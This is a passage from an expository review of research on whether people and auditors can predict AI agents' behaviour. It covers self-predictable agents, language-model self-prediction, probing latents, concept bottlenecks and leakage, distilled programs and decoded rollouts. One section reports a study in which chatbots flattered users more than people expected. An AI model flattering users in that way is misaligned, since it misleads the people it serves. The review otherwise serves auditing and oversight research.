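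Ranking posts is also easier than forecasting an agent over time. Every test pair contained one post from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, so a rough idea of the rule was often enough. When a car changes lanes, it changes what it will see next, so one wrong forecast can make later ones wrong too.

### What people find simple

Compactness resembles description length in information theory, and Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring it that way. Psychologists have good evidence that people find short descriptions easier, as long as they use features people already know.

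In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman (2000) had people learn categories defined by logical rules. For each rule, he counted the features in the shortest equivalent formula, including repeats. "Red and square" has two. "Red or square, but not both" has four, because it has to be written as "red and not square, or square and not red". A rule that holds when an odd number of three features is present has ten. Across 41 logically different types of category, the difficulty of learning a category rose in proportion to this count.

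In those experiments the relevant features were few and easy to see, so participants didn't have to think of a feature such as commas for themselves. Feldman's law therefore describes how hard a rule is once people have the right features. The feed experiment shows how badly people can do without them. Like other measures of simplicity, the count also depends on the vocabulary used to state the rule.

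Planton and his co-authors found something similar in the work on memory for binary sequences mentioned earlier. In five experiments, people listened to or watched a repeating sequence made of two elements and tried to notice when one element was wrong. The researchers described each sequence in a small language of repetitions and alternations, in which one pattern can sit inside another. The longer the shortest description, the more complex people judged the sequence and the worse they were at noticing errors. The length of the shortest description fitted the results better than six rival models, and it improved on predictions based on how often each element followed the other. By this account, a gait that repeats the same four phases should be easy to follow.

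People are worse at recognising when there is no pattern. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, but Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, report that sequences that switch about 60% of the time look most random to people. Such a sequence is slightly easier to predict than a coin, with 0.97 bits of entropy per step instead of 1. They also found that the difficulty of encoding a sequence was a better predictor of how random it looked than its objective randomness was.

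A robot that chooses left or right by tossing a coin will therefore seem to go in streaks, and an observer may think it has habits it doesn't have. RPC does little to penalise random choices, so someone auditing an RPC agent could make this mistake.

### Scripts and goals in a grid world

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* comes closer to the case of an agent acting over time. Its participants predicted the actions of agents in a grid ten squares wide, with walls and coloured blocks. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions, stay still, or pick up or put down a block.

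The researchers wrote ten scripts for the agents. One agent walked up until it hit a wall and then down until it hit a wall. Another kept visiting a green, a blue and a purple block in turn. A third worked out the shortest path to a green block, picked up the block and carried it to an empty corner.

Participants watched three earlier runs by the agent and the first 20 steps of a new one, then predicted its next five actions. Random guessing among the six possible actions would be right about 17% of the time. ROTE, the program the researchers were testing, correctly predicted 52% of the scripted agents' actions over several steps. People's accuracy did not differ significantly from ROTE's, either for the next action (p = 0.31) or over several (p = 0.17).

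This null result does not rule out a real difference, but near-perfect accuracy would have been visible in the results. The scripts contained no deliberate randomness, so someone who knew the script could have predicted nearly every action. Participants mispredicted many actions even after seeing four stretches of behaviour.

In a related experiment, 25 people predicted the actions of other people who were acting out the same scripts. They were worse than ROTE at predicting repetitive patterns, such as going up if possible and otherwise down, but better at predicting clockwise patrols of the grid and tasks with a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner.

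A program that searches for the shortest path is longer than one that walks up and down. To a person, though, "it's taking the blocks to the corner" is one idea, and it covers detours they have never seen. This agrees with the observer model in robotics, in which people expect a robot to pursue its goal efficiently. However, the comparison is only with ROTE, and the researchers warn that the split between goals and repetition doesn't explain all the differences between tasks.

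People should be able to predict a self-predictable agent fairly well if training under a bit limit leaves it with a clear goal that it pursues directly. If the agent instead settles into a fixed routine with no visible purpose, people may predict it less well than a machine does, even though the routine is short.

No published experiment seems to have settled the question by varying an agent's limit on bits and measuring how well people forecast its behaviour. Researchers could do this in the grid world by training RPC agents at several limits, showing people the same number of runs from each, and asking them to predict the next five actions in familiar and unfamiliar layouts. They would have to compare agents that earn similar rewards, since a tightly limited agent might be easy to forecast only because it stood still instead of doing the task.

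### Guessing a chatbot's character

People also try to anticipate language models, usually from a description rather than past behaviour. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and flattery.

The researchers compared these predictions with a score taken from inside the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To get the score for empathy, for example, they had the model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. The difference between its average internal activations in the two cases gave a direction b. The score for a participant's instructions was then

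s = a · b / ‖b‖,

where a is the model's activations at the end of the instructions. The score measures how far the activations lie in the direction of empathy.

People's predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all 15 traits the researchers could analyse (0.68 for empathy). But people misjudged the level of 11 of these traits. They expected their chatbots to be more encouraging, honest and empathetic than the scores indicated, and less serious and less inclined to flatter. The average error was 1.2 standard deviations of the individual errors for "encouraging" and 1.8 for "serious".

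People knew roughly which instructions would make a chatbot more empathetic, but not how empathetic it would be. An auditor who has to decide whether a system flatters too much needs to know how much it flatters, as well as which instructions make it flatter more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores are not observations of what the chatbots did. When the researchers tested the scores on instructions written to produce five levels of a trait, the requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up. Karny and colleagues also concede that converting people's coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look too extreme. Some of the error may therefore come from how it was measured rather than from people's predictions. Testing people's predictions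 against an RPC agent's latents instead of its behaviour would raise the same doubt.

About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before they talked to their chatbot. Afterwards they trusted it more than the others did (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Their chatbots also ended up with traits similar to those of the others' chatbots. Greater trust is not a sign of better forecasts, as with the people who stood too close to HERB.

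### Whether a language model predicts itself best

Researchers can ask a language model to predict its own behaviour, then compare its predictions with those of an outsider who has seen the same behaviour. If the model's predictions are more accurate, some aspect of its behaviour is easier for the model to predict than for the outsider.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Looking Inward*, using models that are now outdated. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour to answer questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, such as what the second character of its reply would be or whether it would give an even number. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

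On sets of prompts that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model in general, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

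Training a model to predict itself might make its behaviour more regular, as RPC is designed to do. Binder and colleagues tested whether this explained the advantage by choosing prompts on which the model's behaviour had similar entropy before and after training, and found that the advantage remained.

The researchers suspect that the model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed on long replies. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. If this is right, a model can predict its own behaviour by running it early, without having any short description of it that a person could use.

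Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Me, Myself, and π*, that models can have this advantage without any training in self-prediction. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a given word of a reply and a decision about an ethical dilemma.

Other tests found no advantage. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Other models judged the same sentences. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. A second review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar failure with judgements of grammar and calls the overall evidence mixed.

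In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models could have predicted the labels without using information about their internal states. This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which Singh and colleagues accept is consistent with a model simulating itself.

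Similarity is the most relevant explanation, for human observers, of why models predict themselves well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that models predict other models better the more alike they are. A model's advantage in predicting itself may be only the extreme case of this, since it is most like itself. According to the paper, models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned abstractions. On either view, a forecaster does better when its features resemble those of the system it forecasts, and people are presumably less like a language model than another language model is.

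But models don't predict every kind of behaviour in themselves better than another model can. Binder and colleagues also asked whether a model would change its answer when a user questioned it, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. The reason may be that giving way under pressure is a habit with a familiar name, unlike an arbitrary detail such as the second character of a reply. Writing quality and commas differ in a similar way, but a single result can't establish that this is the reason.

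A more recent experiment used questions closer to those of an audit. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which did not affect the calculation, the model made the error in 1 of 30 replies.

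Any programmer can understand the short rule "it trusts the names and doesn't do the arithmetic", but few would think of it before seeing the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how such changes would affect their own replies, and the models became much better at it, even for prompts from a source they had not trained on. The researchers leave open whether the models do this by consulting their internal states. The forecasters in this experiment and in the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o were all language models, so neither shows how well people would do.

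## Latents that people can read

An auditor who could read an agent's latents would not have to guess its rule from its behaviour alone. Suppose one number in a driving agent's latent were the distance to the car ahead and another were the agent's speed. The auditor could watch both numbers on a few drives, note the values at which the agent brakes, and use them to predict when it will brake on later drives.

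For this to work, the number must stand for something people recognise, such as a distance. It must also keep that meaning in situations nobody has checked, such as heavy rain, and the policy must act on it. A number might track distance well by day but badly at night. It might also track distance perfectly while the agent brakes in response to another number, such as one that tracks brake lights.

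Each condition needs its own test. Researchers test whether a latent contains the distance by training a *probe*, a small separate model that takes the latent as input and estimates the distance. To test whether the meaning is stable, they have to run the probe in kinds of situation it was not trained on. To test whether the policy uses the number, they have to *intervene*, which means changing only that number and seeing whether the agent brakes.

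### Familiar features in game-playing networks

Some learned features are already familiar to people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. People and AlphaZero both play to win, so it makes sense that some of the same concepts would be useful to both.

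In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that predict the next image of a video game. IRIS turns each image into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. DIAMOND produces the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang recorded both models' internal activations on 10,000 frames each of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and Pong, a simple table tennis game. Linear probes estimated quantities in the game's memory as weighted sums of the activations, and Zhang compared these estimates with the true values.

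The table gives the results for Breakout as R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

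A linear probe can't locate the ball from raw pixels but can locate it fairly well from both models, IRIS and DIAMOND. The paddle and the score are as easy to read from the pixels as from the models, so those results don't show that the models learned anything. In Pong, which has fewer objects, R² for the ball reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

Some layers contained the ball's position in a form that a linear probe could not extract. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a small neural network scored 0.91. The amount of usable information in a latent therefore depends on the probe.

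These probes test only whether familiar information is present. Zhang tested them on frames that weren't used in training but came from the same game, so the results don't show whether the features keep their meaning in new situations. Both models also learn to predict images, which encourages their latents to keep information about visible objects. RPC doesn't predict images, so its latents may keep less of what a person would see.

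To test whether IRIS uses the features, Zhang pushed its activations along the direction a probe had found for a quantity and measured how much the predictions changed. Larger pushes changed them more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these features, but a large enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

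### Information the policy may not use

An encoder can pass on information that the policy ignores. For example, a photograph of a road shows the colour of every car, and a probe might recover those colours from a driving agent's latent even if they never affected the driving.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that a world model can be bad even when probes succeed or the agent earns high reward. They studied three well-known latent world models on three simple control tasks. Probes usually recovered positions with little error but were less accurate for velocities, especially when the models learned from images. They also ran each latent dynamics model forward and scored how well its predicted latents matched the ones the encoder later produced, with 100% being perfect. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, one version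 of TD-MPC2 earned 865 points, almost as many as a version that received the exact physical state (878). But after 30 steps, the first version's latent predictions scored only 5%, compared with 83% for the other version.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for an inaccurate latent dynamics model. If so, an auditor could read such an agent's current latent correctly and still learn little about what the agent will do from the model's forecasts.

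A model can also rely on features that people don't recognise. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a model with 192 internal numbers to predict two colliding objects. They then changed those numbers once, along a combination of only four directions, to represent a change in one object's velocity. Without further help, the model predicted the path the object would have taken over the next 12 steps. Unlike Zhang, they compared their changes with random and wrongly targeted ones. A similar attempt to edit positions failed their controls. The four directions that changed velocity did not correspond to four physical variables, so people can reliably steer a model without being able to say what each part of it means.

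A limit on bits should help with this condition, because it pushes the agent to discard information the policy doesn't use. But information that the latent dynamics model can predict uses none of those bits, so it may stay in the latent even if the policy doesn't need it.

### Whether different learners find the same features

If every capable learner ended up with much the same features, people might find an agent's latents familiar without special effort. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

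The critics argue that the usual measures exaggerate the trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects them for the similarity that larger networks would show by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removes most of the growth in overall similarity, but larger models still agree more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can remove a real trend in overall similarity, so they consider the question open.

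Another objection is that some of the similarity does not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike (0.864 on a standard similarity scale) than trained ones (0.612). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar activation patterns may reflect spurious correlations rather than shared content.

The most relevant test for agents used models that predict the effects of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained the same kind of predictor on top of several different image encoders. With training, the predictors built on transformer encoders became more similar in which situations they placed close together. The one built on ResNet, an older type of image network, did not. It was also the worst at planning on four of the five tasks, so its result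 is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis that capable models converge.

Even a full match between two models' latent spaces would not make the latents readable. Measures of similarity between whole latent spaces don't test what each coordinate means, so two models can match on which traffic situations are alike even if neither has a coordinate that represents distance or speed.

### When training can recover the true variables

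Suppose the world has two variables, a car's position x and its speed v, which vary independently and each follow the same standard bell curve. A latent containing x and v would be easy to read. A latent containing

(x + v)/√2 and (x − v)/√2

would have exactly the same information, but each number would mix position with speed. The data can't show which version is right. The probability of a pair depends only on x² + v², and the squares of the two mixed numbers add up to the same total. The second latent is the first one rotated by 45 degrees, and any other rotation would fit equally well.

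Researchers call variables *identifiable* if training on enough data is guaranteed to recover them, up to some stated ambiguity. RPC's objective does not identify its latents, because it gives renamed versions of them the same reward. Other objectives can identify latents under particular assumptions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that predicts latents while keeping their overall distribution close to a bell curve. If the true variables also follow a bell curve, the method recovers them up to a rotation. A linear probe could then read every variable, even if no single coordinate means anything. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that this result concerns passive observation and does not identify the effects of the agent's actions.

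The recovery also depends on how the data were collected. With a simulated robot arm, it worked when the arm moved randomly in all directions but failed when a goal-directed policy controlled the arm, because the arm then visited only a narrow range of states. Self-predictable agents may have the same problem, because training encourages them to stay where their models predict well, and narrower experience gives less evidence about which variables are separate. For example, if a car's speed is always proportional to the gap in front, its data give no evidence that speed and distance are separate variables.

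Training needs a further assumption to choose among the rotations. *DSReg* (2026) assumes that each variable is linked to a different set of other quantities, and looks for the rotation with the fewest links. When its assumptions hold, it provably recovers each variable separately, without a decoder. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a similar condition, under which the latents match the true variables, though their order may differ and each may be rescaled separately.

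A person still has to find out that the seventh number represents speed, which takes a few labelled examples or an experiment that changes the speed and shows which number changes. If two variables have the same links, *DSReg* can't separate them without extra information. For the cautious car, a researcher could supply that information by varying the gap while holding the speed fixed.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

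A designer who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can choose the features in advance. In a *concept bottleneck*, one network g turns the observation s into concepts that people have named, such as "the door is open", and a second network f chooses the action from those concepts alone:

π(s) = f(g(s)).

The network g needs images labelled with the correct concepts, and an agent may see millions of images in training. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of labels by collecting them in rounds. In each round, the current policy plays the game and saves some of the images at random, so that they aren't all nearly the same. Several concept networks then guess the concepts in each image, and an annotator labels the images on which their guesses disagree most. The researchers train g on these labels, then freeze it while f learns to earn reward. The improved policy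 collects the images for the next round.

| Game | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | Labelling error of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 million | 500 | 0.24 |
| DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door) | 4 million | 300 | 0.30 |
| DynamicObstacles (avoiding moving obstacles) | 1 million | 300 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 0.82 |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 0.87 |

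(The error for PixelCartPole is a mean squared error, and the others are shares of wrong labels.)

Even with so few labels, LICORICE earned nearly 100% of the reward of an agent that was given the true concepts. In PixelCartPole and Pong, that agent had the highest possible score, so the lists of concepts left out nothing important. The labels came from the games' code or memory, which stood in for a perfect human annotator. When GPT-4o, a now outdated model, supplied the labels, LICORICE earned 83% of the reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other games.

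Collecting labels in several rounds matters because concepts learned in one set of situations may not carry over to another. When all the labels were collected in a single round, the reward in PixelCartPole fell to 53%, and the average concept error was four times as high. Similarly, concepts that an auditor has checked on ordinary drives could be less accurate on unusual ones.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the policy acts on its concepts. In DoorKey, altering only whether the door was open or closed changed the agent's action. Auditors need this kind of evidence, and a bottleneck makes it easy to collect.

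### Information that leaks through a concept

A concept unit can carry information that its label doesn't mention. Suppose a driving agent has a unit for "car ahead" that scores 0.9 when there is a car ahead on a dry road and 0.8 when the road is wet. Both scores round to "yes", so the unit looks accurate. But the policy can use the difference to brake early only on wet roads. An auditor who sees only a "yes" for "car ahead" wouldn't know that the road surface matters.

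*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this *leakage* as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output, c the plain yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the exact scores. If half the roads are wet, the plain concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the agent will brake early and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

The problem also arises without a contrived example. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that exact scores contained much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Leakage grew as the researchers added random concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores are a simplified projection of the original data and preserve some of its structure.

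Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the fault to the training objective. It requires each unit zⱼ to contain its concept cⱼ but doesn't forbid it to contain anything else. They therefore add a penalty,

KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ),

where x is the input, p is the encoder's distribution for the unit, and q is a forecast of the unit from the concept alone. The penalty is zero only if the input adds nothing to what the label already gives. It has the same form as RPC's information cost, except that RPC's forecast comes from the agent's own model and this one comes from a label people understand. A designer could in principle use both, so that an agent paid for information that neither its model nor a human concept accounted for.

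Blocking leakage can make an agent perform worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a set of concepts as a way of grouping situations, and notes that one group may contain situations that call for different actions. If a car's concepts don't include children near the kerb, a strict bottleneck makes the car drive the same way whether or not a child is there.

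*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model with some leakage can be more accurate while still responding properly when people correct its concepts. One objection is that users can then no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list.

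The reply is less convincing when the aim is to forecast actions. If a fixed policy receives only yes-or-no concepts, someone who knows those concepts and the policy's rule can work out every action, including the bad ones. With leakage, the same person can predict the wrong action without any sign that something is missing. But a car that brakes for children is better than one that predictably doesn't, so adding the missing concept is usually the better remedy.

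### Symbols without names

Labels are unnecessary if the machine forms its own categories. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, trained an agent in the usual way, froze its encoder, and sorted its latents into 64 clusters. A new policy then learned to choose an action from the cluster number alone. An auditor could in principle read such a policy as a table with 64 rows.

In Go on a 7×7 board, using the symbols did not measurably weaken the agent, which won 99.1% of its games with them and 98.5% without them. The policy depended on the symbols, since replacing one with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. A symbol's frequency was a poor guide to its importance. Making random moves whenever symbol 47 appeared, which was in a third of positions, lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing the same for symbol 16, which appeared less than half as often, lowered it to 51.8%.

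The win rates may overstate how well the method works, because the opponent was easy to exploit. Another agent's encoder gave every position the same symbol, and that agent still won 98% of its games. In Breakout, the symbols reduced the reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is going, and that a cluster of similar still images doesn't show this.

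The symbols also have no names, so a person has to look at examples of symbol 16 and decide what they have in common. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random starting points, the groupings matched only partly (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical). An auditor who had learned what the symbols meant might have to learn them again if the designer reran the clustering.

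In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) applied eight symbols to the latents of V-JEPA 2, a large video model. The symbols differed significantly between kinds of human action but provided only 0.04 to 0.12 bits about which kind a video showed, although eight symbols can carry up to 3 bits. A statistically reliable connection can therefore be far too weak for a person to use.

### Policies rewritten as short programs

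Another approach keeps the latents unchanged and replaces the policy with a simpler one. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 simple policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks, to the behaviour of expert neural networks. In their most successful procedures, the simple policy plays the game, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, and the simple policy trains again on all the examples collected so far. The simple policy thus learns what to do after its own mistakes, which the expert might never make.

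To measure readability without asking people, the researchers translated every policy into plain Python, with each calculation written out, and recorded how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Running time stood for the effort of working out one action by hand, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, a large decision tree takes a long time to read, but choosing an action means following only one branch. Trees did better on running time, while small networks could do better on size.

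One of their examples drives a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5, the program pushes left if the car is rolling left at 0.01, but pushes right if it is rolling left at only 0.005 or rolling right at 0.01. Anyone can work out the correct action from the formulas with a calculator, but people are likely to remember the rule as "push the way the car is already rolling", which is wrong when the car is rolling left at 0.005.

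Making policies readable reduced reward more on some tasks than on others. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, but none of the simple policies solved Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers, compared with Pong's 20. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability on a moon-landing task and a tree did in Pong, so no type of policy was best on every task.

The method needs readable inputs, though not concept labels. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used versions that supply the positions of objects instead of images, so the method did not have to find familiar features itself. A tree over an agent's 50 unnamed latents could be just as short but mean nothing to a reader. Short programs can also be hard to anticipate, as with the feed that ranked posts by their commas, although that matters less to an auditor who has the program. If the designer deploys the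 original network and uses the program only to explain it, the auditor's forecasts will fail wherever the two differ.

### Teaching people the machine's features

People can also learn features from a model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

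To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's latent space along which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are latents from the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions with few nonzero coordinates. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

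The next two stages left fewer than 2 in 100 candidates. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did. People might have been able to learn some of the rejected concepts, since the first test used a network as the student.

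The grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then solved new puzzles. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, that all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after this teaching. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where they are attacking, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

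An answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose, so the study came close to measuring whether people can learn to anticipate an agent from its own features. The result is encouraging, but the participants were four of the best chess players in the world. Comparing the same four people before and after also can't fully separate learning a concept from practice at this kind of puzzle.

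Chess also made the teaching easier because AlphaZero's moves are good, and a grandmaster who sees one can work out its purpose. An arbitrary habit, such as the shelf robot's order, has no purpose to work out. The concepts are directions in one particular network's latent space, so an auditor would probably have to repeat the search for every new agent.

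## Showing people the agent's predicted future

The four grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's features before they could anticipate more of its moves. People may be able to skip this step if an agent has a latent dynamics model. The model can forecast what the agent will do, and a decoder can turn the forecast into pictures, so an auditor can watch the predicted future without understanding the latents.

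### From one camera image to a short film

A decoded rollout starts from a single observation, such as the current image s₀ from a car's camera. The encoder E turns the image into a latent z₀, and the policy π chooses an action a₀ from it. The latent dynamics model m predicts the next latent from z₀ and a₀. The policy then chooses its next action from this predicted latent, without waiting for a new image, and the cycle repeats for as many steps as the auditor wants. Finally, the decoder D turns each latent into an image:

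z₀ = E(s₀),  aₜ = π(zₜ),  zₜ₊₁ = m(zₜ, aₜ),  ŝₜ = D(zₜ).

Played in order, the images ŝₜ make a short film of what the agent will do if the model is right. An auditor who wants to know whether the car will overtake a lorry can watch the film to see whether it pulls out. If the policy or the model involves chance, each run shows only one possible future, so the auditor needs several runs.

Roboticists already use such films to choose actions. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) had a robot arm's policy propose several short action sequences, added some simple movements, and predicted and decoded the result of each. A second model then picked the most promising film. The arm's success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 66%. The second model's scores for predicted films had a correlation of 0.66 with its scores for real ones, so the predicted films contained useful information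 about the future, at least for another model and over ten steps. Predicting in latent space took 0.59 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for a model that generates video by diffusion.

A film of the agent's predicted future helps only the people who see it. It adds to what the auditor knows beforehand, the k in p_H(y | k, e), but a pedestrian who can't see it finds the car as hard to anticipate as before.

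### How much a forecast from inside the agent helps

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained neural networks to forecast the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. One of the agents, MuZero, plans by trying out futures in a learned model. Forecasts of its moves were correct 40% of the time when the networks were given only its current position and move, and 87% of the time when they were also given the future it had explored most often.

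Two other agents didn't plan with a model, so the researchers trained a separate model for each and ran the agent's policy inside it. With accurate models, these rollouts gave even better forecasts than MuZero's plans did. The researchers then made accurate modelling harder, for example by shrinking the models or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agents' moves. This generally hurt forecasts of actions more when they were based on rollouts than on plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that a policy run inside a poor model ends up in situations that weren't in its training, and so behaves differently than in the real game.

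Self-predictable agents should have less of this problem, because their training keeps them in situations where their models are accurate, and RPC's agents performed better than others when they had to act on predictions alone. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model to predict video of 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors clustered in situations that were rare in the training data, which an agent that sticks to familiar situations seldom visits.

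In unfamiliar situations, however, the same finding counts against showing people the agent's predicted future. An agent with narrow experience has a model that is very accurate in a small part of the world but untested elsewhere. The Sokoban forecasters were also neural networks trained on up to 50,000 examples, so people might gain more or less from an agent's rollouts than those networks did.

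### A decoder for an agent that never needed one

Eysenbach and colleagues gave RPC no decoder, so an engineer would have to add one. The engineer would freeze the agent so that its behaviour didn't change, record pairs of camera images and latents, and train a network to recover each image from its latent.

The decoder can draw only what the latent determines. Suppose the car ahead is black half the time and white half the time, and the latent doesn't record which. For a pixel on that car, with 0 for black and 1 for white, a decoder that outputs the value c has an average squared error of

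½c² + ½(1 − c)²,

which is smallest at c = ½. A decoder trained this way therefore paints every car grey. A decoder trained to make realistic images would paint a sharp black or white car and be wrong half the time. An auditor can at least see that the grey car is a compromise.

When an agent compresses its observations tightly, the decoder has to fill in much of the detail. In one RPC agent, only two coordinates of the latent received any new information. The latent might still encode things that the model can predict, such as the position of the agent's own legs, but probably not the colour of a stranger's coat.

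### Predictable latents that still show the scene

The obvious remedy is to reward the encoder for keeping enough information to redraw the scene. This seems to conflict with predictability, since much of a scene is unpredictable. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tested how serious the conflict is.

Their first test used artificial observations of 102 numbers. Two of the numbers were a signal that moved by exactly the amount of the agent's action at each step. The other 100 were noise, drawn afresh every time. An encoder compressed each observation into a latent of up to 100 numbers and trained on the loss

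L = (1 − λ) L_rec + λ L_temp.

L_rec measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the observation. L_temp is low when the current latent can be matched to the next observation and action. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

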